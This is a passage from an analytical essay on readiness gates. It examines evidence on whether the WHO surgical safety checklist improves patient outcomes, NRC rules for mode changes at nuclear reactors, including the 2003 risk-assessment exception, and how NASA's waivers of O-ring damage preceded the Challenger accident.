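A defender of gates can reply that the checks are sound and the failure is in implementation, so managers need to get people to carry them out. The differences between hospitals support this. In Britain, teams attempted the time-out in 42% of operations at one hospital and 100% at another, while the type of surgery made no detectable difference. If the list were unworkable, no hospital should have reached 100%. Two studies in the systematic review also recorded compliance above 90% after staff training.

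Improvements have been harder to sustain. The Bedford accident's effect on missing checks had disappeared by the end of the following year. The review cites a study by Böhmer and colleagues in which staff reported 40% better cooperation and communication three months after their hospital introduced the checklist, but no improvement after two years. The Bedford pilots had also been through refresher training. Organisations that judge a new gate by its first few months are probably judging it when it is close to its most effective.

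Getting people to complete the list can also conflict with getting them to pay attention. In Hannam and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals, the New Zealand hospital from the WHO study had much higher compliance than its neighbour, and nurses alone led its checks. At the neighbouring hospital, surgical, anaesthetic and nursing staff shared the lead, and at least two of the three groups took part more often when a check did happen. The hospitals differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that shared leadership increased participation. But a manager who tracked only completed stages would have copied the hospital with the less engaged teams.

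The reply is weakest where many different teams skip the same item. Careless staff should miss items more or less at random, but sign-out did worst in every hospital in the table. Sign-out has no fixed moment and competes with other work. Similarly, most crews at one airline in the cockpit study ignored the prescribed sequence for a particular checklist and simply read through the list. Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that the procedure might not suit real flights. These are faults in the design of the gate, and more training would mean asking people to work around them indefinitely.

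Designers can fix some of these problems. During the cockpit study, one airline rewrote an approach checklist that had made pilots stop partway and remember to resume when it was time to tell the flight attendants to sit down. A hospital could likewise tie the sign-out to a specific event, such as the last stitch, and have observers check whether more teams complete it.

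## Do patients do better where a surgical checklist is used?

Surgical teams skip many of the checks on the WHO checklist, but some hospitals that adopted it have reported large falls in deaths and complications. Researchers have compared outcomes with and without the checklist in several hundred thousand patients, so surgery is a good place to study whether a readiness gate reduces harm.

Most of the studies measured only patient outcomes, which don't show whether the checklist caught the faults it lists. Using a checklist could help patients by improving teamwork, even if no check ever finds a fault. A check might also find a missing instrument every week without affecting the death rate, because someone would have noticed in time anyway.

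### What the three pauses are meant to find

| Pause | What the team confirms aloud | Faults this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, before anaesthesia | Identity, procedure, site and consent; mark on the site; working pulse oximeter; allergies; difficult airway; preparations for heavy bleeding | Wrong patient or operation; a dangerous drug for this patient; no equipment for a difficult airway; no quick way to replace blood |
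| Time-out, before the incision | Names and roles; identity, site and procedure again; expected difficulties; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display | Wrong site; missing antibiotic; equipment that is missing or not sterile; missing scans |
| Sign-out, before the patient leaves the theatre | Procedure as recorded; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery | A sponge left in the patient; a mislabelled specimen; a risk that recovery staff don't know about |

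Some of these faults are far more common than others. Before the eight hospitals studied by Haynes and colleagues adopted the checklist, about 44% of patients who needed an antibiotic did not get it at the right time. Surgery on the wrong side is so rare that even a large study may not include any cases. Better antibiotic timing could therefore show up in infection rates within months, while preventing every wrong-side operation would make no visible difference to most of the results below.

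### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, all within a year. The patients were at least 16 and having surgery other than heart surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication before discharge fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The death rate fell at seven of the eight hospitals, and complications became less common at all eight, although the change in complications was statistically significant at only three.

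This kind of comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved in the meantime. The researchers decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some operating rooms, because staff would have carried the new habits into the others. They kept the study short so that slow improvements in surgery would affect the results less, and noted that American hospitals in a large quality programme showed no substantial change in 2007.

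People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). A data collector was in the room for 37.5% of patients, and adjusting for this did not change the result. This is only partly reassuring, because staff at all eight hospitals could have known they were in a WHO project even when no one was watching.

### Ontario makes hospitals report their use

In July 2010, Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this policy as a natural experiment. At 101 hospitals, it compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with one after, leaving out the months around the change. The comparison covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after.

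The death rate, adjusted for differences between the patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, which is roughly what chance can produce across 101 hospitals.

The estimated odds of death were 9% lower after adoption, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 20% lower to 3% higher. The lack of a statistically significant fall therefore does not show that there was no fall. The interval does rule out anything like the halving in the eight-hospital study, so Urbach and colleagues are right that too small a sample cannot explain why they failed to find such a large effect.

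A modest effect is another matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the death rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% threshold, a simple comparison needs about this many patients in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A study needs about 4,700 patients per group to detect a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, but about 148,000 per group to detect a fall from 1% to 0.9%. The Ontario study had only about an even chance of detecting a true 10% reduction in deaths. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points was real, about 64 deaths were avoided in three months.

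The complication figures are less reliable than the death figures. They come from administrative records, which showed wound infections after 0.61% of operations before hospitals adopted the checklist. The rate in the eight-hospital study, where trained staff looked for complications, was 6.2%. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, as 61% were day cases, but Urbach and colleagues accept that real changes in complications may not have shown up in such records.

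### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials account for general improvement over time better than before-and-after studies do. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* includes two randomised trials, both flawed.

Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals in a stepped-wedge trial. Each specialty began without the checklist and switched to it at a randomly chosen time, so for most of the trial some specialties were using it and others were not. In 4,475 operations, the complication rate was 19.9% without the checklist and 11.5% with it. The death rate was 1.6% without it and 1.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

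The trial left out 25.6% of the operations in the checklist phase because the teams had not complied, and nobody established why they hadn't. If teams tended to skip the checklist in difficult or hurried cases, leaving these out would have made the checklist group look healthier. Patients in the checklist group were also more likely to be having emergency surgery, which biased the comparison in the other direction. Imbalances like this are hard to avoid when there are only five specialties to put in random order.

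Chaudhary and colleagues randomly assigned 700 patients at an Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. The death rate was 10% without the checklist and 5.7% with it. The overall complication rate was 52% without it and 46% with it, but that difference was not statistically significant. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in. They may also have used habits learned from the checklist when operating on patients in the other group, which would have made its benefit look smaller.

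### Comparing patients who got the checklist with those who did not

*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017) covers 44,814 planned operations at 497 hospitals in 27 countries, each of which collected data for one week in 2014. Of the 4,538 patients treated without a checklist, 44 (1.0%) died in hospital, compared with 163 (0.4%) of the 40,245 treated with one. After adjustment for age, illness and type of surgery, the odds of death were about half as high with the checklist. About 17% of patients in each group had complications.

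This combination is odd, because a list that prevents errors ought to prevent complications too. Perhaps hospitals that use checklists are also better at treating complications. Abbott and colleagues accept that their result could simply reflect better care in hospitals that routinely use the checklist.

The two results also come from different statistical models. The model for complications allowed for differences between countries and between hospitals. The equivalent model for deaths did not produce a stable answer, so the researchers allowed only for differences between hospitals. Checklist use varied widely by country, averaging 62.5% in the quarter of the sample with the lowest use and 98.7% in the quarter with the highest. Some of the apparent effect on deaths may therefore be due to differences between health systems.

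*Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, by Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, compared full with partial use of the checklist at five English hospitals after it had become compulsory. The researchers recorded which of its three parts teams completed for 6,714 patients in 2010 and 2011.

| Parts completed | Patients | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 16.9% | 1.4% |
| One | 270 | 15.2% | 0.4% |
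| Two | 2,052 | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 4,172 | 9.7% | 1.0% |

After adjustment for risk, patients whose teams completed all three parts of the checklist had 43% lower odds of a complication than patients whose teams completed none. There was no such pattern for deaths, but only about 60 patients died. Mayer and colleagues estimate that completing the whole checklist for every patient would have prevented 14% of complications if the checklist caused the whole difference, but they expect the true figure to be lower.

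The sign-out seems unlikely to account for a drop in complications from 13.6% to 9.7% by itself, even though the steady fall looks like the effect of completing more of the checklist. In 93% of the cases with two completed parts, the missing part was the sign-out, which happens when the operation is over. By then it is too late to correct a late antibiotic or an unprepared airway. The sign-out can still catch a missing sponge and improve the handover to recovery staff, so it may prevent some complications.

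There are at least two other explanations. Teams that complete a sign-out may be more careful throughout the operation. Or an operation that goes badly may leave no time for a sign-out, in which case the complication would explain the missing check.

A Dutch hospital study by van Klei and colleagues, which Urbach and colleagues discuss, shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it in full and 57% higher for patients whose teams did not complete it. The earlier patients had no checklist either, so its absence cannot explain why the later ones did worse. A more likely reason is that teams completed the checklist less often for the sickest patients. If so, part of the 77% reduction is also due to which patients got the full checklist.

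### Did the list catch the faults on it?

None of these comparisons shows whether a check found anything. The most direct evidence on that comes from SURPASS, a longer Dutch checklist that follows the patient from admission to discharge. Staff could mark each item "yes", "not applicable" or "intercepted by checklist". "Intercepted by checklist" meant that nobody had done the task when staff reached the item, so they might have forgotten it without the list.

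de Vries, Prins and colleagues, in *Nature and timing of incidents intercepted by the SURPASS checklist*, collected roughly the first 1,000 completed checklists from each of six hospitals. Staff had marked 6,312 interceptions on 6,313 checklists. These were unevenly spread, as 40.6% of the checklists had at least one and a single checklist had 36.

| Item | Share of checklists with an interception |
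|---|---|
| Anaesthetist's instructions on ventilation after surgery | 7.4% |
| Prescriptions at discharge | 6.1% |
| Removal of dentures before surgery | 4.8% |
| Anaesthetist's visit before surgery | 4.1% |
| Instruments available before surgery | 4.0% |
| Confirmation of the correct patient | 0.4% |
| Discussion of pathology results | 0.1% |

Most of these are ordinary omissions, and the checklist evidently found a lot of them. The figure for the correct patient means that in one case out of 250, staff had not yet confirmed the patient's identity when they came to that item. They presumably had the right patient in nearly all of those cases.

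Only 14.2% of the interceptions happened in the operating theatre, compared with 54.8% before it and 31.0% after. The theatre part of the checklist has fewer items, but its interception rate was still the lowest after de Vries and colleagues adjusted for the number of items and for how much of each part staff completed. They think the earlier checks left fewer faults to find at the time-out. If so, a hospital that uses only the WHO list, which begins just before anaesthesia, will find missing instruments and prescriptions later, when fixing the problem is more likely to delay the operation.

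Interceptions dropped at first, then stayed high for the rest of the study. This is some evidence against the formality view, that people stop looking as the list becomes familiar. But the study ended after about 1,000 checklists per hospital, so it cannot show what happened once the list was years old.

Because staff reported the interceptions themselves, the total could be too low or too high. Staff may not want to record their own omissions, and in an earlier sample of 250 procedures, observers counted three times as many interceptions as staff reported. But anyone who used the checklist as a set of instructions, doing each task when they reached it, could have marked every item as intercepted.

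Even an exact count would not give the detection rate, which also requires the number of faults that the list missed. If staff found instruments missing in 40 of every 1,000 cases, the true number might have been 41 or 400. De Vries and colleagues note that, for a single patient, a checklist with no interceptions could likewise mean flawless care or faults that nobody corrected. An earlier study found fewer complications and deaths at the same hospitals after they adopted SURPASS, but the researchers call any link between an intercepted incident and a prevented injury "hypothetical".

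The eight-hospital study offers indirect evidence. Besides outcomes, Haynes and colleagues recorded whether patients received six safety measures. The share receiving all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so more than four in ten still missed at least one. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56.1% to 82.6%, partly because three hospitals moved the injection from the ward, where delays were frequent, to the operating theatre. This lasting change in hospital routine would help patients even if no one asked about antibiotics at the time-out.

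Preparation for heavy bleeding hardly improved, even though staff were supposed to ask about it. Among patients whom the team expected to lose at least half a litre of blood, the share with adequate intravenous lines at the incision rose from 58.1% to 63.2%, which could be due to chance. The share fell at six of the eight hospitals, but a rise from 32% to 100% at one of the others offset these declines in the average.

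Infections fell at sites 1 and 5, but an increase in the measures that the researchers tracked could explain the improvement only at site 5. There, correct use of antibiotics rose from 29.8% to 96.2% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the list worked by making sure that patients got their antibiotics. Site 1 already gave antibiotics correctly to 98.1% of patients, and 94.1% received all six measures. Neither figure improved, but infections fell from 4.0% to 2.0% and complications of all kinds from 11.6% to 7.0%.

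Few studies have counted the most serious errors the checklist is meant to prevent. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* found two studies that reported operations on the wrong side. In a German study of 12,390 neurosurgical operations, the rate fell from 0.03% to zero, which was not statistically significant. In an Indian study of 152 patients, there was one such operation before the checklist and none afterwards. The checklist may well prevent such errors, but outcome studies of this size are too small to show it.

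### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the studies disagree about which outcome improves as well as by how much.

| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
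| Haugen and colleagues | Stepped-wedge trial, Norway | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Randomised trial, India | 10% to 5.7% | 52% to 46%, not significant |
| Abbott and colleagues | Without and with the list, 27 countries | 1.0% and 0.4% | 16.9% and 16.7%, not significant |
| Mayer and colleagues | None and all of the list, England | 1.4% and 1.0%, not significant | 16.9% and 9.7% |

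Small numbers of deaths would explain some of this. Every study in the table had a lower death rate with the checklist, and most of those without a significant difference had too few deaths to detect a moderate one. Chance is a harder explanation to accept for the 27-country study, which found no effect on complications even though more than 7,500 patients had them.

Whether patients do better with a checklist remains uncertain even when the studies are pooled. Abbott and colleagues combined 11 studies, with 453,292 patients, and found 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications with the checklist. But they estimated that almost 90% of the variation between the results came from something other than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. The main analysis excluded studies of modified checklists, including both randomised trials, but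 adding these two and three other studies made little difference.

Selective publication could inflate the average. Thousands of hospitals have adopted the checklist, so some will see improvements by luck, and Urbach and colleagues point out that these hospitals are the most likely to publish. Their study avoids this problem because it included nearly every hospital in the province. Abbott and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies in their pooled results and found none, though with 11 studies such a test can easily miss them. Some of the reported benefits are also too large to be entirely due to a checklist. The significant reductions in complications in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* range from 34% to 67%, but only about half of surgical complications are thought to be preventable.

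#### Rich and poor countries

In the same review, the benefit appeared to depend on where the hospital was. Deaths fell significantly in three of the four studies from developing countries that measured them, but in none of the 13 from developed countries. Poorer hospitals often start with more complications, so they have more room to improve, and they may not already be doing what the checklist asks for. Before the eight-hospital study, all four sites in high-income countries routinely gave antibiotics in the operating theatre, compared with one of the four elsewhere.

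Both counts are less reliable than they appear. One of the three favourable results from developing countries comes from the Indian study of 152 patients, where the reported percentages work out to one death before the checklist and none after. The review also counts site 1 of the eight-hospital study, where deaths fell from 1.0% to zero, as the hospital in Jordan. But Haynes and colleagues place sites 1 to 4 in high-income countries, so site 1 must be in Toronto, Seattle, London or Auckland. If results from single hospitals count, one of the 13 studies from developed countries found a significant fall in deaths.

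Checklists may still help patients more in poorer countries. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the lower-income sites and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the high-income sites, but only the drop at the lower-income sites was statistically significant. Complications, though, fell significantly in both groups. When Abbott and colleagues divided their 27 countries by income, they found similar results in each group.

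#### Training, teamwork and compulsion

Another explanation for Ontario's result is that hospitals adopted the form without changing how their teams worked. The province required no formal team training before hospitals began reporting. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but many checks can be skipped even when reported use is this high. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Urbach and colleagues also found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that adopted it late.

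Some of the benefit that studies attribute to the checklist may come from training. In an American study by Bliss and colleagues, complications fell from about 24% to 15.9% after three sessions of team training, and to 8.2% when teams also used the checklist, though the last figure comes from only 73 patients. In a British study by Morgan and colleagues, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% after a teamwork course and six weeks of coaching to improve use of the checklist, while they fell slightly in a comparison group. That study was also small and did not adjust for differences between the patients, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it does not support the idea that training reliably makes the checklist work.

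If the benefit comes through teamwork, that would explain why complications fell at site 1 without any gain in the six measures. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, and all had to introduce them with the checklist. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how consistently teams held these briefings, so the teamwork explanation remains a guess.

Later reviews have not resolved the dispute. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies from 2009 to 2021. None of them was randomised, and the largest is still the Ontario study. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, still describes the benefit as an association.

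Alex Haynes, who led the eight-hospital study, advised against regulations requiring the checklist. In *Study*, an interview Hospital Peer Review published soon after his results, he said the list looked simple but involved a complex change in how teams behave, and that such changes "are not things you can impose upon people". By then England and Wales had made the checklist compulsory, giving hospitals a year to introduce it.

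## Does an unmet condition stop the transition? Reactors and spaceflight

Surgical teams with a compulsory checklist must ask its questions, but they still decide what to do about a bad answer. At American nuclear power plants, most of these decisions are set in advance by rules. If required equipment is out of order, operators generally may not take the reactor to a higher mode. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA's process depended much more on argument. Engineers had known about the fatal fault for years, and managers had repeatedly agreed to fly with it.

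### How the rules tie startup to working equipment

A reactor is closer to full power in a lower-numbered mode, but what each number means depends on the type of reactor. Pressurised-water reactors use high pressure to keep their water from boiling and make steam in separate generators, while boiling-water reactors make steam in the reactor vessel.

| Mode | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
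|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Power operation |
| 2 | Startup | Startup |
| 3 | Hot standby | Hot shutdown |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Cold shutdown |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Refuelling |
| 6 | Refuelling | – |

In a 2003 Federal Register notice, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that a limiting condition for operation (LCO) comes with instructions on what operators must do if they do not meet it, and usually how long they have. For example, a pressurised-water reactor may need two trains of component cooling water in modes 1 to 4. (A train is a set of pumps, pipes and valves that can do the job alone.) If one train fails at full power, operators have 72 hours to restore it before they must shut down. The NRC requires both trains because the plant should be able to survive any single failure, which it could not do with one train already out.

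Two general rules turn these conditions into a gate. LCO 3.0.4 bars operators from entering a mode with a condition unmet. SR 3.0.4 also bars entry if they have not successfully completed the condition's tests, called surveillances, within the specified interval. An overdue pump test can therefore stop a startup even if nobody has found a fault in the pump.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to start up. Under guidance quoted in *Recommended Revision to NRC Inspection Manual Chapter (IMC) 9900*, operators should similarly judge a system inoperable if they can't rely on it, even if it would work at that moment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Nuclear Safety Catch at the Susquehanna Nuclear Plant* describes operators who followed this principle. Some pipe sections threatened one of two air-conditioning units in a room containing emergency cooling pumps. The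 operators had no analysis to prove that the pumps could manage with one unit, so they declared the pumps inoperable. Workers removed the pipe sections within five and a half hours.

The older version of LCO 3.0.4 had many exceptions. In 1987, NRC staff accepted one for indefinite operation. Nearly all conditions with a time limit of 30 days or more also had their own exceptions, as did many with a limit of at least seven days. None of these exceptions required operators to assess the risk first.

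### The 2003 change

The industry's task force, TSTF, began drafting a more flexible rule in 1999. The industry argued that holds made maintenance staff hurry and that plants were spending considerable resources on startup problems that hardly affected safety.

The older rule also treated similar faults very differently. Operators had 72 hours to fix a cooling train that failed an hour after startup, but they could not start up if it failed an hour before. NRC staff accepted the time allowed at full power as a reasonable benchmark, because most safety systems matter more as power rises. Unlike a failure at power, however, starting up with a known fault is a choice. One commenter argued that if an assessment found such a startup acceptable, it should not matter whether plants did it routinely. The staff replied that plants should take even small risks only when necessary, and that these startups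 should be "the exception rather than the rule".

Since the NRC approved the change, known as TSTF-359, in April 2003, plants that adopt it have had three ways to enter a mode with a condition unmet:

- **LCO 3.0.4(a)** keeps the old permission for cases in which the plant could stay in the new mode indefinitely.
- **LCO 3.0.4(b)** is the general waiver that the industry had proposed, which requires a risk assessment first.
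- **LCO 3.0.4(c)** covers specific values, such as the radioactivity of the cooling water, where the specifications explicitly allow entry.

When operators discover that they have missed a test, they can sometimes treat the equipment as operable until they do the test. The new wording also lets them move up a mode in the meantime.

The main innovation is the second route, (b), which lets operators show that the plant is safe enough without the equipment for a while. Under the older rule, they usually had to show that the equipment worked. They still bear the burden of proof, but whether a plant is safe enough is more open to judgement than whether equipment works.

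#### Equipment that the exception leaves out

The NRC kept a fixed prohibition for some equipment, and this part of the proposal became stricter as TSTF revised it. The August 2000 draft called for a more rigorous analysis before a plant started up without higher-risk equipment. Under a revision in early 2001, such equipment would "typically" not qualify for the exception, and by February 2002 a plant needed the NRC's prior approval to use the exception for it.

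Groups representing the owners of each reactor design compiled the lists. Some accidents are more likely during startup or shutdown than at full power, and fewer backup systems may be available, so the groups looked for equipment that could matter more during startup or shutdown. The table gives the main examples and the modes that a plant may not enter without them.

| Equipment | Westinghouse | Combustion Engineering | Babcock & Wilcox | Boiling-water reactors |
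|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | All |
| Auxiliary or emergency feedwater | 1–4, if needed for startup | 1–4 | 1 | Not listed |
| High-pressure injection of cooling water | 4 | 4, and 3 at lower pressures | Not listed | 1–2, in most designs |
| Shutdown heat removal | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4 |

For everything else, the NRC relies on several safeguards. Operators may use the exception only if they are likely to finish the repair within the usual time limit, which still applies after they enter the new mode. Their assessment must cover all equipment that is out of order, and they must revisit it before each further mode change. NRC inspectors can examine the assessments. The NRC also tracks unplanned power changes and requires a report when the rules force a shutdown, so a plant that changes mode and then has to shut down because the repair isn't finished in time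 will attract attention.

Some commenters on the proposal were unconvinced. One pointed out that existing regulations required plants to assess and manage maintenance risk but did not define any level of risk as unacceptable. The NRC replied that plants adopting the change would have to commit to more specific guidance, under which they should not voluntarily enter a configuration that adds more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage.

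Another commenter asked what would stop a plant from "simply hoping" to finish a repair in time, then returning to a lower mode and trying again if it didn't. The staff conceded that this was "feasible from a legalistic perspective" but said it would indicate a poorly run plant and bring close scrutiny. They also confirmed that plants could reuse old assessments that still fitted the plant's condition. Reuse is sensible if the circumstances are the same, but it also makes each exception easier to obtain than the last.

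### A startup with one pump under repair

Suppose a pressurised-water reactor is in mode 5 and ready to start up at 6 am on Monday, except that mechanics are repairing a pump in one of its two component cooling water trains. They expect to finish at noon on Tuesday, 30 hours later. The times are invented, but the case follows an NRC example in the Federal Register (2002).

| Situation | Older rule | Rule since 2003 |
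|---|---|---|
| One cooling train out | Wait in mode 5 until Tuesday noon | May enter mode 4 on Monday after a risk assessment |
| The repair takes longer than expected | Keep waiting in mode 5 | Return to mode 5 if it is not finished by 6 am on Thursday |
| Both cooling trains out | Wait | Wait |
| A required diesel generator also out | Wait | Wait |

The 72-hour limit starts when the plant enters mode 4. The plant may have less time than that, because the cooling train also serves equipment that removes heat from the reactor, and losing that equipment could trigger a stricter limit.

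Operators can assess the risk with numbers, judgement or both. The NRC's formula for the added chance of core damage is:

added probability = (R₁ − R₀) × d

R₀ is the usual yearly frequency of core damage, R₁ is the frequency with the equipment out, and d is the time without it, in years. As an invented example, suppose R₀ is 2 in 100,000 and losing the train raises it to 6 in 100,000. Over 72 hours, the added probability is 0.00004 × 3/365, or about 1 in 3 million. This is about one-thirtieth of the guidance's limit.

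Yearly risk also depends on how often a plant uses the exception. American reactors averaged 2.1 startups a year in the five years before the change. If this plant started up every time with the same train out for 72 hours, its yearly risk would rise by about 3.5%. That is still small, but a plant could accumulate such exceptions, each acceptable by itself. The NRC expected the total to stay low because plants would seldom use the exception, but the rule sets no quota on its use.

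The new rule can also catch dangerous combinations of faults that the old one missed. The time limits mostly cover one piece of equipment at a time, but two faults that are tolerable separately could be dangerous together. An assessment of the whole plant can find such a combination if the assessor understands how the systems depend on each other.

### A shutdown provision that could have worked in reverse

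The NRC approved the exception generically so that plants could adopt it without a long separate review. Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, applied in September 2003. Wall (2004) notified the plant's owner of the approval six months later, in *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2*. But an oversight in a generic change can spread to many plants.

One such oversight involved the rules for shutting down. Operators who can't repair equipment in time often have to take the plant to cold shutdown (mode 5 in a pressurised-water reactor). The industry argued that mode 4 could be safer for short repairs. According to an NRC document, this is because a plant that loses its outside electricity supply in mode 5 depends on backup electrical power to keep the core cool, but in mode 4 it can also use a steam-driven feedwater pump. Moving from mode 4 to mode 5 also creates opportunities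 to lose cooling or water.

For reactors made by Combustion Engineering, the resulting change affected 26 specifications, including the one for component cooling water. It mostly let plants stay in mode 4 for repairs instead of continuing to mode 5. But LCO 3.0.4(a) lets a plant enter any mode in which it may stay indefinitely with the equipment out of service. A plant in mode 5 with a broken cooling pump could therefore have gone up to mode 4 without the risk assessment that (b) requires, by using a provision written for plants that were shutting down.

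The NRC noticed the problem while reviewing applications from individual plants, and in July 2009 it asked the industry to fix it. By then the agency had approved two of the three affected proposals. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) added a note to each provision under which (a) does not apply when a plant enters the relevant mode during startup, so operators can enter that mode only under (b).

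Both rules had seemed reasonable when reviewers considered them separately. Correcting an approved change can also draw objections. NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, complained that two plants had already adopted the version for boiling-water reactors when other applicants learned that they would have to meet a further requirement to get NRC approval. It wanted a more rigorous process for revising approved changes.

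### Mode changes that broke the rules

Operators can break a written prohibition without realising, because unlike an interlock it does not block the action. Plants must report many such breaches to the NRC. A *Licensee Event Report* (1982) from Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi, describes the plant moving from refuelling to cold shutdown without the required number of cooling loops operable and running.

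Nearly 40 years later, operators at Susquehanna took a reactor above 26% power even though two channels of its protection system, which automatically shuts the reactor down in an emergency, were inoperable. LCO 3.0.4 prohibited this. NRC inspectors found that the plant had also failed to report the breach within the legal limit of 60 days. Even with a fixed rule, outside inspection helps reveal when the rule has failed.

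A *Licensee Event Report* (1982) from San Onofre, in California, describes a safety injection pump that did not produce enough pressure when operators tested it in mode 4. Another of the pumps was recirculating water from a storage tank, so the plant no longer met the limiting condition. If the tested pump was already weak when the plant entered mode 4, the readiness gate missed the fault and a later test caught it.

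At Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, a test during startup in July 1983 found that a valve in the high-pressure cooling system opened too slowly. This gate stopped the plant from continuing with the fault, but the system may already have been faulty six days earlier, when operators shut the reactor down by hand. Assuming it was, the NRC's *LER 293/83-039* estimates that the earlier shutdown carried a 5.2 in a million chance of core damage.

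Rules about permission to enter a mode can't prevent a reactor from changing mode without anyone deciding that it should. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Nuclear Inspection* describes a loss of cooling at River Bend, a boiling-water reactor in Louisiana that was in cold shutdown. A worker took more than an hour to open a valve, partly because of the paperwork needed to enter a radiation area. Operators restored cooling when the water had reached 196.7°F, about three minutes before it would have passed 200°F and put the plant in hot shutdown.

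These cases show how breaches are discovered but not how common they are, because a plant can report only the breaches that someone notices.

### Challenger and the waivers that became routine

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, published its report that June.

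Before each flight, the companies that built the shuttle's parts certified in writing that the parts were ready. NASA then reviewed their evidence at successive levels, from its centres up to headquarters. Reviewers at each level could question the evidence, but they relied on the level below to report problems.

Two rubber O-rings sealed each booster joint. Engineers did not expect hot gas to damage them, but found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. In 1982 NASA concluded that it could not count on the second ring if the first failed, so a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The joint broke NASA's rule that such parts should have a backup, and in 1983 NASA waived the rule for it.

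More serious damage occurred on a flight in April 1985, when gas burned through the first ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the second. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, responded with a formal launch constraint, meant to prevent further flights until engineers had dealt with the problem. But the manager of the booster project waived the constraint for the next six flights and then for Challenger's last flight. According to the Rogers Commission, the senior officials who approved that launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

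In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how the damage came to seem acceptable. Engineers would find something unexpected, acknowledge it as a risk, analyse it and conclude that the joint still had enough margin. The shuttle would then fly and return safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

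The Rogers Commission emphasised poor communication, flawed decisions and pressure to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan argues instead that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, in an organisation where schedule pressure had become a normal part of the work, and did not knowingly break the rules to save time. If she is right, making managers follow the procedures more strictly would have helped little, because the procedures allowed them to accept the fault.

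#### Who had to prove what

On the evening before the launch, temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would make the O-rings slower to seal. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous shuttle launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers in a private discussion, and the company recommended launching.

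Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that they normally had to prove a shuttle was ready to fly, but that night he felt they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Robert Lund, the vice-president who had supported the engineers and then changed his mind, gave similar testimony.

The shift mattered because nobody had flight experience near freezing. That gap would be enough to stop the launch if the engineers had to show it was safe, but it would leave them unable to show it was unsafe.

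They could have made a stronger case with the data they had. Their charts showed a bad leak on the coldest flight, but also a leak on a flight at 75°F, which made the connection with temperature look weak. The charts left out the flights without damage. When the commission included those flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.3%. This calculation is easier to do in hindsight, when one knows which variable to examine.

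Vaughan adds that tough questioning was normal at Marshall, and that its managers routinely demanded numbers from anyone making a technical argument. In most reviews this standard helped screen out weak arguments for flying, but the night before the Challenger launch it worked against a weak argument for waiting.

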